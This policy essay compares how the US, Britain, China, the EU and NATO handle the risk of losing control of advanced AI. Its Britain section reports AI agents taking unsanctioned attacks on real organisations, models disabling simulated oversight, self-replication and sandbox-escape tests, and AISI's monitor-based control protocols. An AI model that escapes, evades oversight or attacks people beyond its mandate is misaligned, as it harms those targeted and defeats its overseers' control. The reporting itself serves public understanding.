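Congress was only a little more cautious. The fiscal 2026 act contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of which promote adoption. One requires security standards for the companies that supply the Pentagon's AI, to guard against insiders, tampering and poisoned training data. But it also requires the department to weigh the benefits of those standards against the harm of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to favour speed, given what Hegseth wrote.

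The Pentagon's oldest rules on human control concern weapons. Its Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can satisfy the directive by deciding where and when to deploy a weapon that then picks its own targets, without a person approving each shot. The deputy secretary can waive the normal review for an urgent military need, and the fiscal 2026 act requires the department to tell Congress within 30 days of a waiver. NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive and an annual review.

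These constraints are real and officials answer for them, so the United States has arguably reached a weak form of step five for autonomous weapons. But they do little about extinction risk. A weapon that fires at the wrong people may kill hundreds, while the scenarios that worry researchers involve general-purpose models that could reach computer networks, laboratories and people willing to help them. Such a model does not have to be part of a weapon, so the directive might not apply to it.

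### Two amendments to the fiscal 2027 bill

In June 2026 two House members from North Carolina proposed much bolder measures for the next defence bill. Pat Harrigan, a Republican, wanted the Pentagon to prepare for AGI as it prepares for a war, and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, wanted it to stop using systems it might not be able to control.

*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Chief Digital and AI Officer. Its staff would run classified and unclassified war games about crises caused by advanced AI, then write response plans that cover working with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters. They would also look for gaps in the Pentagon's legal authority to act. Survey respondents had complained that the government has no process for turning a warning sign into a decision, and this initiative would come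 close to one.

The amendment would also define AGI, which Congress did not do in 2025. Harrigan defines it as a system that matches or exceeds human experts across many fields, including cyber offence, persuasion and self-improvement. The department would sort such systems into tiers by their capabilities, including "model autonomy" and "strategic deception". All generals, admirals and senior civilians would take a course that included AI safety, alignment and control. At least half the initiative's technical staff would need graduate-level training in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience.

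Much of the rest is about China. A special cell would track Chinese military AI, keep a classified database of its programmes and key people, and report every year. Another programme would develop countermeasures. The initiative would also assess whether the Pentagon should run its own secure project to build AGI, though the text doesn't commit to one. An office set up to prepare for the dangers of AGI might therefore recommend that the government build it. Harrigan could reply that a secure government project would be easier to control than a race between companies.

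*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Foushee, 2026) would order a review of catastrophic risks from the Pentagon's use of AI, including systems that "resist shutdown or evade oversight" and that people cannot reliably contain. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes any loss of human control that normal technical means cannot reverse, whether or not anyone dies. The Pentagon would have to report to Congress within 180 days and publish an unclassified summary.

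She would also bar the Pentagon from spending money to buy, develop or use an advanced AI system that its own tests had found to be an unacceptable risk to human control. A separate clause would ban systems that could, without permission, copy themselves, substantially improve their own capabilities, deceive the people in charge of them or resist shutdown, even if the attempt failed. This would clearly be step five, because the department would give up tools it wants.

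The ban may be too broad to survive. It would cover a system that "could through reasonably foreseeable use or modification" do these things. Models have already disabled simulated oversight in the laboratory, so a literal reading might rule out most of the best models the Pentagon could buy. It would also apply to any system trained with more than 10²³ computing operations, a thousandth of California's threshold for a frontier model. A Pentagon lawyer would probably object that the ban does not distinguish between a model that resists shutdown in a contrived test and one that has done so in service.

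Neither amendment appears among the AI provisions in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), a mid-July comparison of the House and Senate bills. Field lists well over a dozen AI measures, and none mentions AGI or loss of control by name. However, a summary of two very long bills could miss an amendment, and negotiators can still add or remove text before a final vote.

Several of the measures would still help. The bills would create a department-wide programme to report, analyse and fix AI incidents, set security standards for AI agents, and require human oversight. They would also create standards for judging whether AI models add to biological threats. The incident programme could detect an early loss of control even if lawmakers had ordinary software faults in mind. The Senate bill goes further than the House's on autonomous weapons, according to Basumallik and colleagues,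 and would put a detailed policy into law. These measures show that Congress is willing to supervise the Pentagon's AI in some detail, though mostly for reasons other than extinction risk.

### Threat assessments and the AI Action Plan

Each year the Director of National Intelligence publishes an unclassified threat assessment. The March 2025 assessment is organised by actor, with chapters on criminals and terrorists and on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. AI appears mainly as something these actors use or compete over. The analysts judged that China aims to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, but they did not list AI escaping human control as a threat.

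The assessment's format partly explains that omission. It has no obvious chapter for a danger without a hostile actor, however seriously the analysts take it. Intelligence agencies also study foreign countries by law and habit, while the systems most likely to escape control first are probably American. Many officials would see assessing OpenAI's or Anthropic's models as domestic work for somebody else. Even so, an official reading the assessment to decide what to worry about would have found no reason to worry about loss of control, so the document does not reach step two on this subject.

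The White House came somewhat closer to addressing extinction risk in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, though the plan does not mention extinction. It is mostly about winning the AI race, with more than 90 recommendations on building data centres, removing regulation and exporting American technology. Its discussion of danger concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It directs the Commerce Department's testing body, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to work with developers to examine frontier models for these risks.

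A less noticed recommendation in the White House plan is for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, to lead a programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and control research looks for ways to keep a model safe even if it is working against its operators. The plan says developers do not fully understand how their own frontier models work, which makes the models hard to trust in defence, where lives are at stake. Researchers who fear extinction have asked governments to fund the same subjects, though the White House recommended the programme because it wanted AI that soldiers can rely on.

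That overlap is encouraging, since work on control helps regardless of why someone funds it. But it is also fragile, because an agency that wants reliable battlefield software can stop once the software is reliable enough for that use, and may never study how a much more capable system would behave if it had reason to hide its intentions. The plan only partly counts as step three for loss of control, because DARPA has a relevant task but no duty to prevent it.

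### Money and staff

A budget figure for work on loss of control would settle some of these doubts, but the government does not publish one. The available numbers allow only a rough comparison. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, including drones and their software. That is 1,340 times the maximum of $10 million that Congress allowed for the AI Safety Institute when it first funded the institute in fiscal 2024.

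The ratio exaggerates the difference in priority. The figures come from different years, and drones are expensive to build, while testing a model mainly requires skilled people and computing time. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department's laboratories also examine AI models, and their spending is partly secret. It may be fairer to compare the institute's budget with spending on AI from private companies. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy proposal, the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work. That is still 20 times the institute's first budget, and only part of the testing money went on testing for anything like loss of control.

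Bot Mutiny, citing auditors' findings, reports that the Pentagon office running the Responsible AI programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. These posts concern trustworthy AI in general and have little to do with extinction. But if the Pentagon cannot fill ten posts on the broad subject, it is unlikely to have a large hidden team on the most speculative part of it. The Pentagon accepted both of the auditors' recommendations.

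Congress has funded this kind of work through a defence bill before. After the Soviet Union began to collapse in 1991, lawmakers let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons, under what became the Nunn-Lugar programme. Basumallik and colleagues cite this as a precedent for using the defence bill in this way. The AI Futures Steering Committee has no money of its own, but it must estimate in its report the funds and people that advanced AI will require, which may give Congress its first official figure.

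### Calls for a stronger response

In *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (Ball 2026), two former officials from different parties argued in the New York Times in May 2026 that "Washington lacks urgency". Dean Ball had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and helped write the AI Action Plan, and his co-author had guided policy under a different president. They predicted that AI systems would overwhelm a "distracted and sclerotic" government unless it quickly adopted a plan that both parties could support. They also expected AI to speed up its own development, which would leave officials even less time.

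Their criticism has some force because they know how slowly policy gets made. Ball and his co-author wrote of immediate risks to national security and of competition with authoritarian powers, so their criticism should not count as evidence that former officials expect extinction. They want the government to prepare for dangerous AI and America to keep control of the technology's future. Many in Washington would agree with both aims but disagree about which should take priority when they conflict.

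The White House produced the executive order and NSPM-11 within a month, which shows that the administration could move fast. Senate Democrats were unimpressed by the result. In August, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) announced a letter from Warner, the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, and four colleagues, who complained that nobody outside the administration knew what standards it used to judge whether a model threatened national security. Without knowing those standards, companies cannot build models to meet them, and Congress cannot tell whether the standards cover loss of control.

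The administration has since given an intelligence chief a role in overseeing frontier AI. In the autumn it launched the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force whose name uses the government's new term for AI in general. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the task force's plan, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a body that regulates their own safety and security. The task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). This could become step three, since a senior security official now has a part in deciding who writes the rules. But Clayton's power is to hand the work to an industry body, which would then decide how much attention loss of control deserves.

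*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the proposal that reports the Pentagon's spending on commercial AI, would return that job to the government. It names no author, agency or party. The Washington Sun, a news outlet, hosts a copy. It reads like a politician's platform, because the writers complain that AI has "no referee, no rulebook, no accountability" and appeal to the courage of those who would act. It has no legal force, and the administration probably did not write it, since it attacks the present arrangements.

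The plan is based partly on how the US government already handles nuclear materials and dangerous germs. Civilian standards experts, the nuclear laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazards and the safeguards required at each level. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as inspectors do at large banks and nuclear plants, and would have full access to the models and facilities. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would need independent testing before use. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil penalties.

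If enacted, this would take the government through all five steps, and the second would explicitly include loss of control. It is milder than what Gladstone proposed in 2024 because it would not limit the size of models or require a licence to train them. It also leaves out the power to order a shutdown, which nuclear inspectors can rely on, so the examiners would have no stated authority to stop a company from training or releasing a model they consider unsafe.

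## How have Britain, China and other powers treated it?

The threat assessment that American intelligence agencies published in March 2025 had no chapter on dangers without a hostile actor. Seven months later, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke publicly about such a danger, AI systems that might evade human control. Chinese officials had already gone further in a 2024 framework that raises the possibility of AI trying to seize control from people. Britain has funded and staffed work on the risk and done extensive testing, but had passed no law on the subject by early 2026. China has strict AI rules, but its regulators wrote most of them for other purposes.

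### Britain's AI Security Institute

In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, the British government promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Little followed until 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave a new taskforce on frontier AI £100 million. That October he said that humanity might, in the most extreme case, lose control of AI completely, though he told people not to lose sleep over it. A week later, at the Bletchley Park summit, he turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

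The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, published "Future Risks of Frontier AI" the same autumn. The paper found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from very capable AI systems that people had failed to align or control. It also reported that many experts thought this very unlikely and saw few plausible routes to it. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of Parliament's upper house, cites its argument that an AI system would need control over something like weapons or finance to pose such a threat. Publishing the paper put Britain at step two of the scale of priority for extinction itself, a risk few governments have assessed in public. Britain also reached step three that autumn, when the science department set up a Central AI Risk Function whose work includes reducing the likelihood and impact of a loss of control.

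The institute (AISI) grew quickly. It reported 23 new researchers in February 2024 and a technical team of more than 30 that May. By December 2025 its testing team was the largest of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). In 2025 AISI told potential recruits that it had £66 million a year, more than six times the funding cap Congress first set for the American institute, though the years differ.

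Most of that money pays for work on several dangers at once, and AISI does not publish a separate figure for loss of control. The closest available figure is for the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million, some of it from AI companies, and was supporting 60 projects. This is step four, and the money goes to the technical problem that most worries extinction researchers.

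AISI, which tests frontier models, is part of a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but it has close ties to the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, its director at the end of 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the institute works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. Ministers said in January 2025 that they intended to put AISI on a statutory footing. Until they do, it relies on companies agreeing to have their models tested.

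In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications". Their examples were all forms of misuse: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Anyone worried about loss of control could reasonably have taken the new name as a sign that the government was losing interest in that risk.

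The work that followed suggests otherwise. Ministers dropped research on bias and freedom of speech, but AISI kept one team on control and another on alignment. The control team designs procedures to catch a model that is working against its operators. In one, a second AI system monitors the first and flags suspicious actions for a person to check. The alignment team funds research on training methods that would make a model trustworthy in the first place and need as little human supervision as possible, because people will not be able to check everything a very capable system does.

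AISI also measures the abilities a model would need to escape. In its first Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025, it reported that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60%. These tests split the job into parts, such as renting a server or copying a model's weights, so a model could pass most of them and still fail to copy itself in the real world. In March 2026 the institute published a test of whether agents can break out of the sealed environments they run in. In April an open-source agent in one of the institute's environments identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it.

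By late September 2026, AISI had to report that AI agents in one of its own routine cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Government research into loss of control can evidently cause a small loss of control itself, and Britain learned this because AISI chose to publish. In October, the institute's researchers examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets people through software they trust and install. In a separate set of simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than the company's earlier models. The institute has since tightened its testing environment and says there is more to do.

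Hacking skill could also help an AI system escape, and the institute tests for it on simulated computer networks. Experts build these networks with a sequence of weaknesses, and a model has to carry out the whole attack by itself. In spring 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better at such attacks than earlier models. Soon afterwards, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the simulations from start to finish.

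The conditions favour the attacker. AISI notes that nobody defends these networks, that they lack the defensive tools of a well-protected company, and that models are not penalised for setting off alarms. The results are still useful evidence of ability, since a model that can break into a network may be better able to break out of one. They show much less about whether a model would try. The Mythos 5 incident is better evidence on that question.

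### The heads of MI5 and MI6

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, gave fewer than 150 words of his annual threat update in October 2025 to "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" (McCallum, 2025, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*). He covered terrorism, Russia, Iran and China before he came to "one last risk", and even then he first discussed terrorists and hostile states using AI, and how MI5 uses it to search images and messages.

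McCallum was cautious. He called himself a tech optimist, said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", and argued that it would still be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. He did not mention extinction, estimate any odds or announce a team. His only hint of a plan was "We're on the case", which puts the speech at step one. But he had told the public that a danger with no enemy behind it was MI5's business. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted the passage when he asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable, a question the Lords scheduled for debate in January 2026.

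A year later McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. It sits inside MI5 and borrows specialists from AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the National Crime Agency, according to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026). McCallum wants it to "separate the bluster from the realities" and give ministers one agreed view where departments might otherwise offer competing ones. The centre will use intelligence from all sources, according to *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026), so it can combine secret reporting with AISI's tests. MI5 already has two similar centres, one for terrorism and one for threats from states.

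The centre will spend only part of its time on loss of control, perhaps a small part. McCallum's greatest concern about misuse was that terrorists might develop biological weapons, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). He also called AI a risk in itself, saying people had no experience of "facing an actor which is smarter than we are". If threat analysts treat an escaped AI system as an "actor", they can use methods they already have, but they may also read human motives into it.

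The analysts could decide that warnings about loss of control are mostly exaggerated, but even that would be a better basis for policy than no assessment. The terrorism centre sets a national threat level that police forces and venues act on. Publishing a similar level for AI would be much stronger evidence than another speech that the government treats the risk as a priority.

In May 2026 Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, called AI "an unstoppable force" (AM 920 The Answer, *UK cyberspying chief calls AI 'an unstoppable force' and warns about Russia*, 2026). On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point because AI systems might soon build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He wanted countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Woollacott,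 *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, 2026).

Burnham was drawing on AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated the day before. The institute had found that the length of cyber task AI could complete alone was at first doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and it has grown faster still since. These figures measure hacking ability, so they are only indirect evidence about self-improvement. Burnham also had a more ordinary reason to talk about AI that week: an AI-enabled attack had knocked some of the welfare department's services offline. Still, very few governments have a body whose test results can reach the prime minister and then Parliament within two days.

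Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, went further on 5 December at the Doha Forum. She spoke of "potentially catastrophic risks", according to AFP's *Could AI escape human control?*, and listed chemical and biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and the breaking of encryption. She called self-improving AI "imminent" and said that people needed ways to keep its capabilities under control. Asked about her remarks the same day, CIA director John Ratcliffe talked about curing disease and securing food and water.

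*UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reports that Metreweli, the head of MI6, proposed measures including crisis hotlines with China and independent testing of AI models before release. She asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to open their models to testers, but they can refuse. She expected regulation to lag behind the technology and urged people not to wait until the law compelled them to act.

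### British risk documents and the missing law

Other official British documents are less dramatic. The National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies to prepare for, gives most entries a worst-case scenario with an estimated likelihood and impact. The 2023 edition put AI among "chronic" risks, which build up slowly, and gave these no such scenarios or estimates. Its examples of harm from AI were disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness. Officials have since moved chronic risks into a separate analysis. The National Security Strategy of June 2025 treats AI largely as a technology in which Britain wants its own capabilities, much as the Pentagon's planners do.

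The government has done some emergency planning for a loss of control over AI. It commissioned a study from RAND Europe, which recommended in July 2025 that governments and developers agree on what counts as a loss of control and how to detect one. The study also recommended that developers plan how to escalate warnings and contain the system, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents. American security professionals had told the Institute for Security and Technology that they lacked these procedures. But the government may not act on the advice, just as the US government paid for the Gladstone report and did not act on it.

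Legislation has moved more slowly. Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 manifesto, and repeated the idea in the King's Speech that July. By June 2025 ministers had reportedly put off a short AI bill in favour of a broader one. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told MPs she was thinking about specific areas for action "rather than a big all-encompassing bill". When the House of Lords Library briefed peers for the January 2026 debate, it found that Britain had no AI-specific law. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, had just told Parliament that loss of control "warrants close attention".

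### China

China's main official document on the subject is the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published it in September 2024 under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework mostly covers familiar risks, such as biased output, leaked data and help with weapons. Its section on ethics adds that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

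A second version, published in September 2025, gave the idea more prominence by including preventing loss of control in one of the framework's guiding principles. It also proposed grading AI risks by where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. The White House's AI Action Plan, published two months earlier, contains nothing as explicit about AI taking control. China therefore reaches step two on paper, but the framework is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow.

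It is harder to tell what Chinese leaders mean by control. They regularly call for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", but *anquan*, the word for safety, also means security. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" has long also described equipment that foreign suppliers cannot cut off or tamper with, and it can suggest technology that stays within the Communist Party's political limits. An official who asks for controllable AI may therefore be worried about dependence on American chips or about AI that expresses forbidden opinions. Neither concern explains the framework's passage on self-replication, which makes the passage valuable evidence of concern about losing control of AI itself.

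Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control in his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. A leader's words matter more in China than in most countries because ministries and local officials treat them as instructions, but the words are only a first step until somebody acts on them.

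China's national emergency plan, which the Party and the government revised in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside pandemics and cyberattacks among the hazards that officials must prepare for. Later that year, standards officials issued a guide for companies whose generative AI services suffer a security incident. The guide covers products such as chatbots, and an agent that copies itself out of a laboratory would be a different kind of emergency. Even so, the plan gives Chinese officials a recognised procedure to start from.

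China's enforceable AI rules are tougher than Britain's, but they mostly address risks other than extinction. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The regulator uses these powers, and took action against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign. But it tests largely for banned political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy or copyright. The rules also exempt AI that a company builds but does not offer to the Chinese public, so they would not cover an advanced model running only inside its developer's laboratory, where many researchers would expect a loss of control to begin.

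An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. It could become the basis for rules on frontier models, but it does not specifically require anyone to prevent a loss of control over AI.

In China, no single ministry is responsible for the issue. The Cyberspace Administration leads on rules and worked with six other agencies on the 2023 measures, including the ministries for industry, science and public security. The foreign ministry handles diplomacy. In 2025 several universities and state-backed laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association. It represents the country among foreign safety institutes, but it is a network rather than a government testing body like AISI. Any work by the armed forces or the Ministry of State Security would probably be secret.

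China made a specific commitment to human control of AI in November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls this a milestone, but adds that the official AI dialogue between China and the US stalled soon afterwards. When the two countries agreed in May 2026 to resume talks, China's foreign ministry spoke of the development and governance of AI and the welfare of humanity. The Fudan paper is cautious, predicting shared "bottom lines" before any settlement of deeper differences. Much of it concerns the supply of advanced chips, which it treats as the best practical test of whether either side is sincere.

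### The European Union, NATO and other allies

The European Union has the most direct rules on loss of control, although it has little authority over national security. Its treaties leave that to member states, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or security purposes. The AI Office, a civilian part of the European Commission, is responsible for overseeing frontier models.

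Under the Act, developers must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable models. The law presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply, lists four risks that developers must always examine: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies can decline to sign the code but must still comply with the Act, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

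This is step five for loss of control as the code broadly defines it. It is a fairly mild form, because each developer assesses its own model and makes the first judgement about whether it is safe enough. Under the exemption, the Act would also not cover a model that a European army built solely for its own use.

In 2021 NATO's members adopted principles for AI in their own forces, and they kept them when they revised their AI strategy in 2024. One principle, "governability", requires that people can detect unintended behaviour in a military system and disconnect or deactivate it. This is a sensible precaution against loss of control, but it applies only to the allies' own equipment. It does not cover the companies that build frontier models, or an AI system that has learned to avoid being switched off.

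France has given a security body an unusually large role in evaluating AI. In early 2025 the government created an AI evaluation institute under the economy ministry and the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which serves the prime minister. The institute's tasks include analysing systemic AI risks to national security. It coordinates existing laboratories and the national cybersecurity agency, but has no power to license or stop a model.

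Other governments are drawing on British expertise. AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research and testing methods with its Australian counterpart, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement about understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI. Such agreements help small teams avoid repeating one another's work, but they don't bind developers. The wider group of institutes has followed Britain and America in dropping "safety" from its name, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

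By September 2026 some heads of state had also issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel (2026) went much further in the Future of Life Institute's response, *We must pressure AI companies*, arguing for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement.

### Who has gone furthest?

| Power | Official work on loss of control | Who has the job | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
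| Britain | Science office paper in 2023, AISI tests, MI5 assessment centre | Science department and MI5 | No AI-specific powers as of January 2026 |
| China | Safety frameworks of 2024 and 2025 | Cyberspace Administration with several ministries | Assessment and registration of public services, mainly over content |
| European Union | Code of Practice of 2025 | AI Office of the European Commission | Risk assessment and mitigation, backed by fines |
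| France | Research on systemic risks to national security | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | No power to stop a model |
| NATO | Principle that people can switch off military AI | Individual allies | Nothing from private developers |

Britain has done far more than the other powers to assess the risk. It has published a view on extinction, measured the abilities a model would need to escape human control, and involved its intelligence services. The European Union is ahead on rules. Among individual states, China has the strongest control over what companies may release, and it could probably use that power to restrict dangerous capabilities faster than Britain could pass its first AI law. Chinese regulators would need new tests and a way to oversee models that companies don't release, and nothing in the public record shows that they have either.

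None of these powers has put its defence ministry in charge. The United States comes closest, since Congress has legally required the Pentagon to prepare for AGI, but that requirement focuses largely on foreign adversaries. Civilian control has practical advantages. Companies own the frontier models, and AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind who might not have joined an army. A defence ministry would also be judging the safety of technology it wanted to buy quickly. The disadvantage is that science ministries and internet regulators have less say over the military budget, which holds most of the money governments set aside for threats to their survival.

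## Why do officials put rivalry and misuse ahead of loss of control?

On 23 June 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead of the United States. The remark appears in *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks republished. *Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent at The Economic Club*, the prepared text that the Treasury released, omits the remark and mentions AI once, in a list of industries Bessent called "sources of national power". He probably made the remark off script, so its wording comes from reporters.

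Bessent had been making the same case for months. In April he said that failing to win in AI would mean "game over", according to the Star-Telegram's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. The Miami Herald reported that he put the American lead at just three to six months. At the June event he treated safety as one of the things a country needs to stay ahead. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, quotes him on the "very difficult calculus" of balancing innovation and safety so that the country can "maintain our lead".

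Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave an example two days later of why even a short lead matters. If Americans got a model that finds software flaws six days before China got one, they could spend those days repairing the flaws, whereas Chinese hackers with the same lead could spend them attacking. In May President Trump had postponed an order on AI because he did not want to get in the way of the American lead.

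None of these remarks concerned an AI system that escapes its operators, but some mentioned misuse, sometimes alongside rivalry. In Fox News' *Bessent says Trump's 'economic fury' is 'suffocating' Iranian regime*, Bessent asks viewers to imagine "China or some non-state actor" in the lead. Security professionals surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology also put misuse by adversaries first, so the ranking is not limited to one administration's politicians.

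### Threats with an enemy behind them

Intelligence agencies' focus on foreign adversaries affects what they can forecast. An analyst who follows Chinese AI can count chips and data centres, test the models that Chinese companies release, and compare what leaders say with what they fund. The same analyst has far less evidence for judging the risk of a loss of control inside an American company.

Officials take up misuse more readily because it usually looks like an older threat with better tools. Such a threat led Bessent to take on a larger role in AI policy. Mueller reports that banks had warned that advanced models could leave the Federal Reserve's payment systems open to attack. One of them, Fedwire, carries nearly 900,000 transfers a day, averaging more than $5 million each, and private alternatives could not handle all the traffic if Fedwire failed. In April Bessent and Jerome Powell,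 then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of major banks to discuss Anthropic's Mythos model. Bessent then helped shape an executive order that gave the Treasury a new clearinghouse for cyber threats.

The Treasury knew which system was in danger, who ran it and roughly what a failure would do, but nobody can know these things in advance about a loss of control. Still, an escaped AI agent that was good at hacking might attack the same payment systems, so precautions against criminals would also help against it.

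A government also can't rely on deterrence, one of its main tools, to prevent loss of control. It can try to deter Beijing from attacking by threatening retaliation or sanctions that would outweigh any gain, but nobody knows whether any threat would influence an AI system with unintended goals. The people best placed to prevent the problem are engineers at American companies, whom a government would have to regulate, pay or persuade.

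Short deadlines also lead officials to give loss of control lower priority. In the AI strategy the Department of War (2026) issued in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded monthly progress reports on seven flagship projects and the first demonstrations within six months. He also wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises the Pentagon for judging success by how fast it adopts AI rather than how reliable the AI is. Naval planners have since repeated Hegseth's judgement that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

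An official might accept the survey's median estimate of a 33% chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of this happening during a two-year posting is about 8%, and less if the risk is still growing. But Congress could blame the same official within months for a weapon that arrived late.

Some of these causes also help justify the officials' priorities. Until the summer of 2026, most of the evidence on loss of control came from laboratories, while hackers and hostile states had been doing real damage for decades. Then OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, as the Institute for Law & AI noted in August (LawAI 2026). Agencies may take a long time to absorb that evidence. Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*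 that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI's capabilities.

### A race between two states

An official can be afraid of losing control of AI and still want to race. In an example with invented numbers, two states each choose whether to race or to pace their AI development. Pacing means holding development back enough for safety work to keep up. The chance of a catastrophe that hits both states is 10% if both race, 6% if only one does, and 2% if neither does. A state that races alone gains an advantage worth 10, and the other loses 10. If both make the same choice, neither gains an advantage. Each state loses 100 in a catastrophe.

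Each state expects to lose 2 (2% of 100) if both pace, and 10 if both race. If only one races, it expects to come out 4 ahead, because it gains 10 and loses 6 (6% of 100), while the other expects to lose 16.

| Cost of catastrophe | This state's choice | Result if the other paces | Result if the other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Pace | −2 | −16 |
| 100 | Race | +4 | −10 |
| 300 | Pace | −6 | −28 |
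| 300 | Race | −8 | −30 |

If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing yields +4 rather than −2 if the other state paces, and −10 rather than −16 if it races. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states race and get −10, although both would prefer the −2 they would get if both paced.

If the catastrophe is severe enough, the dilemma disappears. Whatever its rival does, a state that switches from pacing to racing improves its competitive position by 10 and raises the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points. Racing is therefore better only if 4% of the harm from a catastrophe is less than 10, which means the harm must be below 250. Above 250, pacing is better even for a state that is certain its rival will race, as the rows for a harm of 300 show.

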